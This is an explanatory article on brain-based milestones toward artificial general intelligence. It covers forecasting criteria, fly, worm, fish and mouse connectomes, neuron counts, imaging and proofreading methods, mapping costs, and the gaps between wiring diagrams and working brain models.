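# Milestones Toward Artificial General Intelligence: Brain Maps, Neuron Models, Complexity Estimates and Insect-Level Systems

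## What an intermediate milestone is and the brain science it relies on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. An intermediate milestone is a checkable achievement short of AGI, offered as evidence of progress toward it. Many proposed milestones are feats for AI systems, such as winning at chess or passing a professional exam. Others come from the study of brains, since the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence we can examine. Four candidates are of this second kind: complete maps of a brain's structure, accurate models of single neurons, estimates of how much computation and information a brain involves, and machines that match an insect's abilities.

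People look for milestones because nobody can check a forecast of AGI before AGI exists. Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts about when machines would be roughly as good as humans at science and mathematics, among other things. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, those who answered in full gave median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The year 2025 has passed, but that hardly tests the forecast, because a 10% chance by 2025 leaves a 90% chance that such machines would arrive later or never.

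Cremer and Whittlestone point out in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) that surveys of forecast dates also don't show why experts disagree, or what kind of progress would change their minds. Even people doing the work can forecast it badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), recalls that Wilbur Wright put powered flight fifty years off in 1901, two years before he helped to achieve it, and that Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often insiders are wrong. He concludes that, short of AGI itself, there will be no sign that everyone accepts as proof that AGI is near. If he is right, a milestone can at most change the probability estimates of people who have worked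 out beforehand what it would mean.

Brain milestones can shift the odds in two quite different ways, depending on how one expects AGI to come about.

Some people hope to copy the brain step by step. In *The case for emulating insect brains*, Collins (2018) proposed a working copy of an insect's brain as an "intermediate objective" on the way to a human one, and thought it achievable within 25 to 50 years. His later survey, *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, sets out a longer sequence, from a worm through the fruit fly, bee and mouse to monkeys. Researchers are supposed to learn something from each animal that they need for the next. Collins also hopes that success with small animals will persuade other scientists and funders that the larger project is worth funding. Attracting support is a good reason to set a milestone, but it doesn't make the milestone good evidence about AGI.

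Other people use the brain as a yardstick for machines built in some other way. They usually measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joe Carlsmith set out several ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would match the brain. One starts from a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate and scales up to the whole. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra used such a figure to estimate how much computing it might take to train an AI. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, and got 10^24 operations for a brain's run from birth to adulthood. She gave this method only 5% of the weight in her forecast. The roboticist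 Hans Moravec had based forecasts on brain comparisons decades earlier. Carlsmith cautions that his methods, if sound, support the claim that some amount of computing is enough, given the right software. They do not give the minimum, because a machine may do the same tasks more efficiently than a brain does.

An achievement can matter a great deal for copying a brain but very little for the yardstick. A complete map of a mouse's brain would be a long step toward copying a mammal's brain, but someone who expects AGI to come from software trained on text has much less reason to care about it, since that software could reach AGI without the map.

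### Three requirements for a useful milestone

A useful milestone is defined in advance, can be checked independently, and would be less likely to happen if AGI were far off.

Fixing a milestone's definition early guards against two kinds of cheating. The first is claiming success on a technicality. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of the first published book of fiction by a computer program. A simple program called Racter produced one in 1984, but the book was a stunt, interesting only because a program wrote it. The second is denying a success by changing the test afterwards, as people did when they decided that chess had never needed intelligence because a search program could play it.

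It is hard to define a milestone so precisely that people can't later dispute whether it was reached. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had a team turn loose ideas from expert interviews into questions with definite answers. A phrase like "major progress by 2030" wouldn't do, because people could argue in 2030 over what counts as major. The team imagined events that would wrongly count as a yes or a no, and adjusted the wording to prevent this. Brain researchers face a similar problem with the phrase "whole brain", which different authors use for very different things. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model whole-brain only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain.

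Outsiders can easily check some milestones. If a team publishes the images behind a brain map, another team can trace the same neurons again and compare. A claim that a system is "as intelligent as an insect" is harder to check, at least until someone names the insect and the task. The achievements that are easiest to check are often stand-ins for the ones people care about. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that practising law requires. The essay recommends real work as a test instead, but this test gets harder as AI improves, because AI takes over the easy jobs and leaves the harder ones. Brain milestones avoid that problem because a fly's brain stays the same. They are very prone to being stand-ins, however, since a map of a fly's brain is not itself intelligent.

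The last requirement, and the one people most often skip, is a link to AGI. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that AGI is near. You also think a certain milestone has a 60% chance of happening soon if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if AGI is far off. If the milestone then happens, you should raise your 25% to 50%. But if the milestone had a 50% chance of happening soon even with AGI far off, you should raise your 25% only to about 29%. The size of the change depends on how far apart those two chances are, not on how impressive the achievement looks.

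Some people once expected that a computer would need real progress toward AGI to win the world chess championship. According to Yudkowsky, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that narrow techniques were enough for chess. He thinks other milestones can mislead in the same way, because the impressive tasks that machines accomplish first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

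Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones more strongly linked to later progress. They interviewed 25 experts about which abilities current methods lacked, then drew a diagram of how those abilities depend on one another. An ability that many others depend on makes a good early warning, or "canary", because progress on it should unlock progress elsewhere. They drew the diagram themselves, without a wider group of experts, and treat it as preliminary.

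McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure informativeness directly. They asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answer to each of a set of questions would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question about brain emulation scored 0.23% of the maximum, while the best question in the comparison, about AI causing deaths on a large scale, scored 6.34%. These scores don't measure how much the answers would change forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The score also falls when forecasters think an event is unlikely, so a low score for brain emulation can mean that they would learn little from it or that they don't expect it to happen.

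### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives most of its input on branches called dendrites and sends its output along a fibre called the axon. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel down the axon. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which neuroscientists often study, however, researchers think that only a few neurons spike and that others pass on signals that rise and fall smoothly.

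A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. Excitation makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and inhibition makes it less likely. A neuron's dendrites combine many of these signals, and Collins stresses that they do more than add them up. The result depends on where on the dendrites the signals arrive and when, so even a single neuron can be hard to model realistically.

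A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports roughly 10^5 neurons and 10^8 synapses in its connectome of the fruit fly's brain, or on the order of a thousand synapses per neuron. To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, slice it and photograph the slices. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how they behave in a living animal. To learn that, researchers record neurons' activity, then use the recordings to set a model's parameters and test its predictions. Recordings cover far less of a large brain than maps could. The largest recordings in mice follow about a million neurons at once, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1% of the brain.

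### Simulation and emulation

Researchers can build a working model of a brain from a map and some recordings. Such a model may be a simulation or an emulation, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. A simulation only has to reproduce the brain's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the brain, at a stated level of detail.

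Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer, which may sound just like the diarist. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary model fails because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Countless different brains could have written the same pages, and training on those pages can't identify which one did.

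The example also suggests a way to tell a simulation from an emulation. The two may be indistinguishable in familiar situations, so a practical test would use situations unlike any the builders used to fit the model.

The phrase "at a stated level of detail" means that a model can be an emulation at the level of whole neurons and leave out all the chemistry inside them. Whether that level is enough is an open scientific question that the definition does not settle. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as separate from whether a model is an emulation, and a crude emulation could easily predict an animal's behaviour less well than a good simulation does.

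For AGI, the distinction matters mainly to people who want to copy the brain. A machine that could do everything a person can would be an AGI even if nothing inside it resembled a brain.

### How many neurons

Neuron counts give a rough sense of how far apart the rungs of the ladder are.

| Animal | Approximate number of neurons | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | whole body |
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | brain |
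| Honey bee | 810,000 to 960,000 | brain |
| Mouse | 100 million | brain |
| Human | 86 billion (plausible range 61 to 99 billion) | brain |

The worm, fly and mouse figures come from *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, a companion to the fly connectome paper. The lower bee figure is for workers and comes from *Arthropod spatial cognition*. The higher one comes from *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*.

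Only the worm's count is close to exact for the species. The fly's exact figure, 139,255, is the number of neurons that researchers traced in one female's brain. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) gives a total of about 199,000. Raji and Potter stained fly brains so that the nuclei of neurons could be told apart, broke the brains down into a suspension of nuclei, counted a sample under a microscope and scaled up. If their total is right, the finished map contains only 70% of the fly's neurons, short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. The scaled-up count is probably too high, since the map lists its neurons one by one, but whether a map meets a percentage threshold still depends on which total is used.

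The figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, which supports an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, supports 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This uncertainty doesn't affect most arguments about milestones, because a human brain has several hundred times as many neurons as a mouse's under any of these estimates.

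The table is not a ranking of ability. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives the cockroach about 1.2 million neurons and male honey bees about 1.15 million. Both have more than worker honey bees, although the workers find the flowers and build the comb.

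## Judging whether a brain has been mapped

A team that announces a brain map may have photographed the brain, traced its neurons with software, or corrected those traces by hand, and years can pass between stages. Zanichelli and colleagues date the photographs of a whole female fruit fly brain to 2018. FlyWire, the project that corrected the traces, dates the release of the corrected map to October 2024. Judging a claim requires knowing how the work is done and what can go wrong at each step.

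### From a brain to a stack of images

Researchers first fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, so the map captures the wiring at a single moment. Fixing and handling can distort the tissue, and damage near the edge of a sample can destroy whole cells. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fly's nervous system but lost a few neurons this way, including some that sense light.

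The next step is to slice the brain, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to do it. A machine can cut the brain into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and collect them on tape for a microscope to photograph later. Or the microscope can photograph the exposed face of a block of tissue before the machine removes a thin layer, repeating this for each new face. Slices on tape can tear, fold or go missing, which makes it hard to follow a thin axon across the gap. Photographing the block keeps successive images lined up, but it destroys the tissue, so nobody can photograph a blurred spot again.

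Axons and synapses are too small for ordinary light microscopes, so researchers use electron microscopes. Berg and colleagues ran seven of them for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue as cubes 8 nanometres on a side. Electron microscopes show cell membranes well, but Jain and Lichtman note that they don't show most of the receptors and ion channels that shape a neuron's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the images often miss gap junctions, which are synapses where current passes directly from one cell to the next. Even a carefully made map can therefore omit a whole class of connections.

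Software then aligns the images into one three-dimensional volume. Misalignment can make an axon seem to stop, or to continue as a neighbouring axon. The joins between separately cut blocks are especially difficult because a little tissue is missing there. In International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski, who worked on the male fly at Google, explained that a generative model fills in the seam so that the tissue looks continuous. This makes tracing easier, but the filled-in tissue is a guess, and a wrong guess could join two axons that were never connected.

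### From images to a wiring diagram

The team that mapped the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* had hoped to trace them by computer, but their machine had 64 kilobytes of memory. They gave up and drew around the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took about 15 years, and the map came out in 1986.

Software now does most of the tracing. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes flood-filling networks, which start from one pixel inside a neuron and work outward, adding the pixels they classify as part of the same cell. They can make two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into fragments, leaving some of its connections not assigned to any neuron. A merge error joins two neurons into one cell that has the connections of both. Merge errors do more damage because a single one can link parts of the brain that have no direct connection.

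Other software detects synapses. In the male fly it found 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them, since one sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Berg and colleagues checked samples and found that about 82% of the detections were real, and that the software had caught about 81% of the real synapses. If those rates hold for all the receiving sites, some 56 million of the 312 million are false and about 60 million real ones are missing. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so an accurate total is no evidence that the individual connections are accurate. The errors matter most for weak connections, because a few mistakes won't hide a link made of twenty synapses, but a link based on one detected synapse may not exist.

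People then proofread the traces by correcting the software's splits and merges. This has been the slowest step. In 2018, a team working on the female fly's brain spent an average of 11.2 hours reconstructing each neuron. At that rate, the brain's 139,255 neurons would have taken about 780 working years of 2,000 hours each. Sebastian Seung, one of the project's leaders, says in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that nobody could have mapped the whole brain manually. After software traced the neurons, proofreading took 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron.

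The male fly's 166,691 neurons took 44 person-years of work, again about half an hour each. The comparison is rough, because the male map includes the nerve cord and the two teams may have set different standards, but it suggests that human labour per neuron did not fall much between the two finished maps. Newer tracing methods may soon reduce it. Januszewski and Jain report that their latest system, PATHFINDER, became faster and more accurate when they added artificial neurons to its training data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest methods cut the most important error rates at least tenfold, enough to make proofreading cost about as much as imaging.

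Finally, researchers label the neurons. They sort them into types by shape and connections, and they use software to predict each neuron's transmitter from how its synapses look in the images. A transmitter is the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse, and it largely determines whether the signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. If the prediction is wrong, a model built on the map may have a neuron exciting others when it should inhibit them, or the reverse.

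Comparing maps helps show how reliable the type labels are. When researchers matched an earlier map of half a fly brain to the full female brain, they had to revise over 44% of the cell types. When Berg and colleagues matched the female brain to the male, they changed the type of only about 4% of the female's neurons. A share of types and a share of neurons aren't strictly comparable, but Berg and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the definitions are converging. Labels for gene activity are less certain. The same team marked 2,905 male brain neurons as using *fruitless*, a gene that helps control courtship, in regions where earlier work with light microscopes had found about 1,994. They can't tell whether they labeled too many neurons or the earlier work counted too few.

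### Expansion microscopy and barcoding

Some researchers hope to replace electron microscopes with expansion microscopy, which embeds tissue in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue with it, making finer details visible under a light microscope. Light microscopes normally blur together details closer than roughly 250 nanometres. If the tissue stretches twelvefold, that limit corresponds to about 20 nanometres in the original tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have traced densely packed neurons in mouse cortex at about this resolution. Some gels now swell more than fortyfold.

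The method's main advantage is that researchers can attach fluorescent tags to chosen proteins and see them in the same images as the wiring. This would replace some of the predicted labels with measured ones. However, uneven swelling distorts distances, and the tags miss proteins in places they can't reach. The worm's tough outer layer, for example, keeps most tags out.

Light microscopy also makes molecular barcoding possible. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins. If a trace breaks and the fragments on either side of the gap carry the same combination, software can join them without a human proofreader. A system for flies called Bitbow puts up to five colours in each of three parts of the cell. This gives fifteen marks, each present or absent, and 32,767 possible barcodes. A fly has more neurons than that, so some must share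 a barcode. This matters only where two neurons with the same barcode run close together, because the software only has to distinguish a fragment from its neighbours.

Barcoding has so far worked only in small demonstrations, and nearly all existing maps at the level of single synapses come from electron microscopes.

### What "complete" means for the male fly

The map by Berg and colleagues is a good test case because they published the fullest account of how complete their map is. International Business Times Australia called it a full map of every neuron and connection, and reported more than 300 million connections. Januszewski and Jain, who helped make the map, put the number at 125 million.

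The claim is well supported for neurons. The software detected 141,780 neuronal nuclei in the volume, and 98.9% of them lie inside a proofread neuron. The map lists more neurons than nuclei because it includes the axons of sensory cells whose bodies lie outside the brain and nerve cord. Because the nuclei were counted in the same animal, this check doesn't depend on the disputed number of neurons in the female brain. The count is also evidence against Raji and Potter's high estimate for the brain, since Berg and colleagues found far fewer nuclei in the brain and nerve cord combined.

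For connections, 94% of the sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites do. The team proofread every fragment with more than 100 connections and left many smaller ones unattached. Most of those are probably fine twigs of dendrites, which receive signals but send few. Both ends lie on proofread neurons in only 40.1% of the 312 million detected connections, which gives the figure of 125 million. Berg and colleagues recommend this share as the best measure of completeness, and they say their map matches or beats earlier ones on the older measures, which count only one end.

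If each synapse has a 40% chance of being in the map with both ends attached, two neurons that share a single synapse will look unconnected 60% of the time, but two that share ten will look unconnected less than 1% of the time. Real losses will be more clustered than this, because a lost twig takes all its synapses with it. Still, the map should be reliable about which neurons connect strongly and much less reliable about which connect weakly. That makes it complete enough for following the main route from the eye to the legs, but not for building a model that needs every input to a given neuron.

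### The record so far

The other maps need the same scrutiny, starting with how much of the animal they cover.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Extent | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | about 5,000, excluding gap junctions and links to muscle | whole nervous system, pieced together from five animals | traced by hand |
| Fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 | brain | finished |
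| Female fly | October 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | brain | finished |
| Female fly (BANC) | June 2026 | about 160,000 | not given here | brain and nerve cord | finished |
| Male fly | September 2026 | 166,691 | 125 million with both ends traced | brain and nerve cord | finished |
| Larval zebrafish (Fish1) | June 2025 (preprint) | over 180,000 cell bodies | 30 million | brain and front of spinal cord | under way |
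| Mouse | April 2025 | 120,000 | 523 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | small fraction |
| Human | 2024 | about 16,000 cells | not given here | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | 104 neurons |

The figures for the fly larva come from the Lifeboat Foundation's *The First Complete Brain Map of an Insect* (2023). Zanichelli and colleagues say a larva's brain has about 10,000 neurons, three times as many as the map contains. They may be counting the neurons of an older larva, or including those in the nerve cord.

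A map of a fly's brain alone omits the ventral nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and coordinates the legs and wings. The cord holds about a fifth of the neurons in the male map. Before 2025, researchers had maps of the brain and the cord, but from different animals. To follow a signal from one to the other, they had to match the cut ends of neurons that run through the neck. These include descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the cord, and ascending neurons, which carry signals back. Berg and colleagues could not match about a third of their ascending neurons to the female brain map, because those neurons' branches in the brain were too small to identify. Mapping a joined brain and cord from a single animal makes this matching unnecessary.

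Two such maps now exist. The female one, called BANC, for "brain and nerve cord", appeared in *Nature* on 8 June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the researchers also identified which muscles and organs the neurons connect to. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* puts the whole nervous system at about 160,000 neurons, which is consistent with the male count. The male map followed in *Cell* in September, nearly a year after its preprint. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map yet by number of neurons, though the fragment of mouse cortex contains far more synapses.

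Mapping more than one animal matters because a single map can't show which features are typical of the species and which are peculiar to the individual. The 1986 worm map combines data from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so it doesn't describe any one worm. Jain and Lichtman report that by 2021 a team could map eight worms in two years. Between worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ, although mostly the same neurons touch one another.

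In flies, Berg and colleagues found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ, 262 found only in males and 69 only in females. The types that differ or are missing in females make up 4.8% of the male's central brain. It is harder to tell whether smaller differences between the two flies, such as the strength of one connection, come from sex or individual variation. Mapping a few more flies of each sex would help.

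### Fish, mice and people

The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a finished map, and its map may be better labelled than any fly's. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, imaged a seven-day-old larva with a light microscope and then with an electron microscope. They had genetically marked excitatory and inhibitory neurons, so the light images show each marked neuron's type. *Fish1* (2025), the site that hosts their data, lists 40,000 neurons labelled this way, whereas the fly maps rely mainly on predicted labels.

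No fish, including this one, had a fully proofread map when Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026. They described one as "upcoming" and announced a preliminary release of another dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, which combines a larva's wiring with recordings of its brain activity. The teams have photographed and traced whole fish brains, but it would be premature to say that anyone has mapped one.

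Complete maps of mammal brains are much further off. The largest finished sample of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes as about one five-hundredth of the whole. The sample contains 200,000 cells according to that page, and 120,000 neurons according to Zanichelli and colleagues; the rest are presumably supporting cells. Proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of the cells. Several groups are now working on volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, or some 2% of a mouse's brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still listed a portion of the mouse brain as a future project. The BRAIN Initiative's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to map an entire mouse brain, and an entire human brain at lower resolution, which the Initiative expects to take many years.

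Zanichelli and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of the human sample, a piece of cortex from the temporal lobe, putting it at 0.00007% of the brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. The larger figure is correct, because a human brain occupies roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, which makes a one-cubic-millimetre sample 0.00007 to 0.00008% of it. The smaller figure looks like a slip, because 0.000001 is one-millionth as a decimal, and adding a percent sign makes it a hundred times too small. Jain and Lichtman also call the sample one-millionth of a brain. People have checked only 104 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about one in 800 million.

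### Storage and cost

The amount of image data grows in proportion to the brain's volume. At two bytes for each 10-nanometre cube, a cubic millimetre requires 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres therefore requires about 1 exabyte (a thousand petabytes), and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that compress such images by a factor of up to 128. At that maximum, a mouse brain would require about 8 petabytes and a human brain 16 to 22 exabytes.

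Cost is the harder obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the same project, uses a budget of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain. A mouse has roughly 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain would have to cost about $14 per neuron to stay within that budget, or $10 if it has 100 million neurons, as other researchers estimate. For a human brain with 86 billion neurons, the limit is a little over $1 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, the mouse brain would cost $7 billion and the human brain $8.6 trillion.

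The price fell 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, from $16,500 to $100, or a bit less than fourfold per decade. At that pace, it would reach $14 around 2040 and $1 around 2060. The summary's chart shows it heading toward $1 by 2030, which would require a hundredfold drop in five years. That could happen only if software does nearly all the proofreading. At the rate of the male fly project, proofreading a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 18,500 person-years, and mouse neurons are larger and branch more intricately than a fly's.

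Price per neuron also makes mammal brains look cheaper to map than they are, because imaging costs depend on volume and a mouse's brain has far more volume per neuron than a larval zebrafish's. The zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, so at $100 per neuron its map costs around $125 million per cubic millimetre. A $1 billion mouse map works out at $2 million per cubic millimetre. To reach that, the price per cubic millimetre has to fall about sixtyfold, compared with sevenfold for the price per neuron. For the $100 billion human map, the price per cubic millimetre has to fall about 1,600-fold.

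## Measuring what a wiring diagram leaves out

A complete map of an animal's neurons and synapses is not enough to predict what the animal will do. The clearest example is the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have had a map of its 302 neurons since 1986, yet nobody has built an emulation that the field accepts. They lack the data to set each neuron's parameters correctly. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

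### How far the worm models have got

OpenWorm, an open-source project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm from its ion channels up. Ion channels are pores in a cell's membrane that let charged atoms through and shape how a neuron's voltage responds to input. One OpenWorm program computes the activity of the neurons and muscles, and another computes how a soft body moves through fluid when those muscles contract. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *OpenWorm* that signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense anything. They also set the neurons' voltage patterns by hand, so the resulting movement is little evidence that the wiring would generate those patterns by itself.

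OpenWorm's February roadmap (2026) describes a model with 302 identical neurons and no feedback from the body. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. The roadmap reports that the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of a real worm's, but it also lists the software that automatically checks movement as broken. A crawling worm takes a second or more to pass one wave down its body, so a 15-millisecond run is too short to test much.

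BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, does have feedback. Its simulated body senses a chemical in its surroundings, and the signal alters how it moves. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model contains 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao's team checked five of those neurons against electrical recordings and set the parameters of the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in a real worm. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a worm does, but it has no other behaviour and includes only 45% of the worm's neurons. Realistic movement is also weak evidence of a realistic brain, since *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) reports realistic fly walking from a worm's connectome attached to a fly's body.

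Other researchers predict activity directly, without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors shrank with more data, that predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### What is missing from the map

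Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) note in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that a connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do. Modellers usually estimate a connection's strength from the number or size of its synapses. If the estimates are wrong, activity in the model will die out on paths that matter to the animal and spread along paths that don't.

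Researchers can't always tell from a wiring diagram whether a connection excites or inhibits. The worm neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which excites many neurons, but SAAD inhibits the neuron OLL because OLL's acetylcholine receptor opens a chloride channel. Another neuron, AFD, can inhibit its partner AIY with one transmitter, but AFD excites AIY overall because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. In a simulation, the wrong sign (excitatory or inhibitory) for one connection can make activity grow uncontrollably in a circuit that should damp it.

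Ion channels affect the timing and shape of a neuron's response. Two neurons with the same inputs can respond differently if one has channels that close quickly and the other has channels that stay open. A model with identical neurons can't reproduce that difference. Sarma and colleagues found electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channels and had to estimate the others from related channels in other animals.

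The worm maps often miss some gap junctions, the electrical synapses that tend to keep connected cells' voltages in step. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) reproduces the worm's irregular switching between crawling forwards and backing up, and proposes that gap junctions and chemical synapses play different roles in the switching. If so, a model without gap junctions could change direction at the wrong times even if every chemical synapse were correct.

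Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals, and many diffuse to cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The worm makes over 300 peptides, many of which work this way, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them. Leaving out even one modulator can matter a great deal. In a 2026 study, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and others tracked ten neurons as worms steered by smell, according to MIT's account on SoylentNews. The neurons fired in a sequence that matched the worm's movements as it reversed, turned and set off again. When the researchers stopped a neuron called RIM from supplying the modulator tyramine, both the firing sequence and the steering were mostly lost, although the worm still had its synapses.

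A map also lacks the rules of plasticity, by which synapses strengthen or weaken with experience. It may show the results of past learning, but a model with fixed synapses can't learn that a new smell means food, as a real worm can.

Finally, preserving the brain destroys its ongoing activity. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that some neurons change which behaviour their activity reflects, depending on the worm's state. A model that starts from the wrong state can therefore respond wrongly even if all its connections are correct.

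### Recording living neurons

To fill these gaps, researchers have to watch neurons in living animals. The most common method for large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, and film the glow through a microscope. Researchers have used this method to record about a million neurons at once in mouse cortex. But calcium rises and falls more slowly than voltage, and the cameras often take only 1 to 30 images per second. Some motor neurons in young zebrafish fire bursts of 40 to 50 spikes per second, and at one or two images per second, a short burst can start and end between images.

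Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness tracks a neuron's voltage, so it can detect single spikes. The signals are weak and the recordings short, but in larval zebrafish researchers are approaching recordings of tens of thousands of neurons at once. Electrode probes are faster still and time spikes to the millisecond. But they record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons near the probe, damage tissue when inserted, and often leave it unclear which neuron produced a signal.

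Zanichelli and colleagues count a brain as fully recorded if researchers record more than 90% of its neurons individually and at the same time. No animal had met that threshold by September 2025. The closest was the larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, followed by the worm, at about half of its neurons. A later essay by Schons still gives half of the worm's neurons as the highest share recorded in any adult animal.

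The worm lags behind the fish partly because it moves so much. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. According to Schons, researchers can record half the neurons in worms held in place but less than a third in worms free to crawl. This appears to conflict with the work of Atanas and colleagues, who recorded about 150 head neurons, or half the total, in freely moving worms. They recorded each animal for 16 minutes at 1.7 images per second. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes an ideal recording as an hour long at more than 40 images per second. The fruit fly has the best large brain map but some of the least complete recordings, with coverage of only 1% according to the same guide.

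A claim to have recorded a whole brain can fail because the team combined partial recordings from many animals, recorded groups of neurons that it couldn't tell apart, or took images too slowly to see spikes.

Even a perfect recording of neural activity would not show which neurons drive which others. If two neurons always become active together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. To find out, researchers have to stimulate one neuron and see which others respond. They usually do this with optogenetics, giving neurons a gene that makes them sensitive to light.

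### The worm's signal-propagation atlas

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They held 113 worms still but awake for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at a single neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded calcium in the others. Coloured markers let them recognise the same neuron in different worms. The pooled recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two thirds of all possible pairs.

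In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The test was strict, and many pairs gave results too variable to judge, so some of the other 94% may also influence each other.

The wiring predicted some of the results. Neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart. But a large share of directly connected pairs showed no influence, and some pairs with no strong path between them showed a clear influence.

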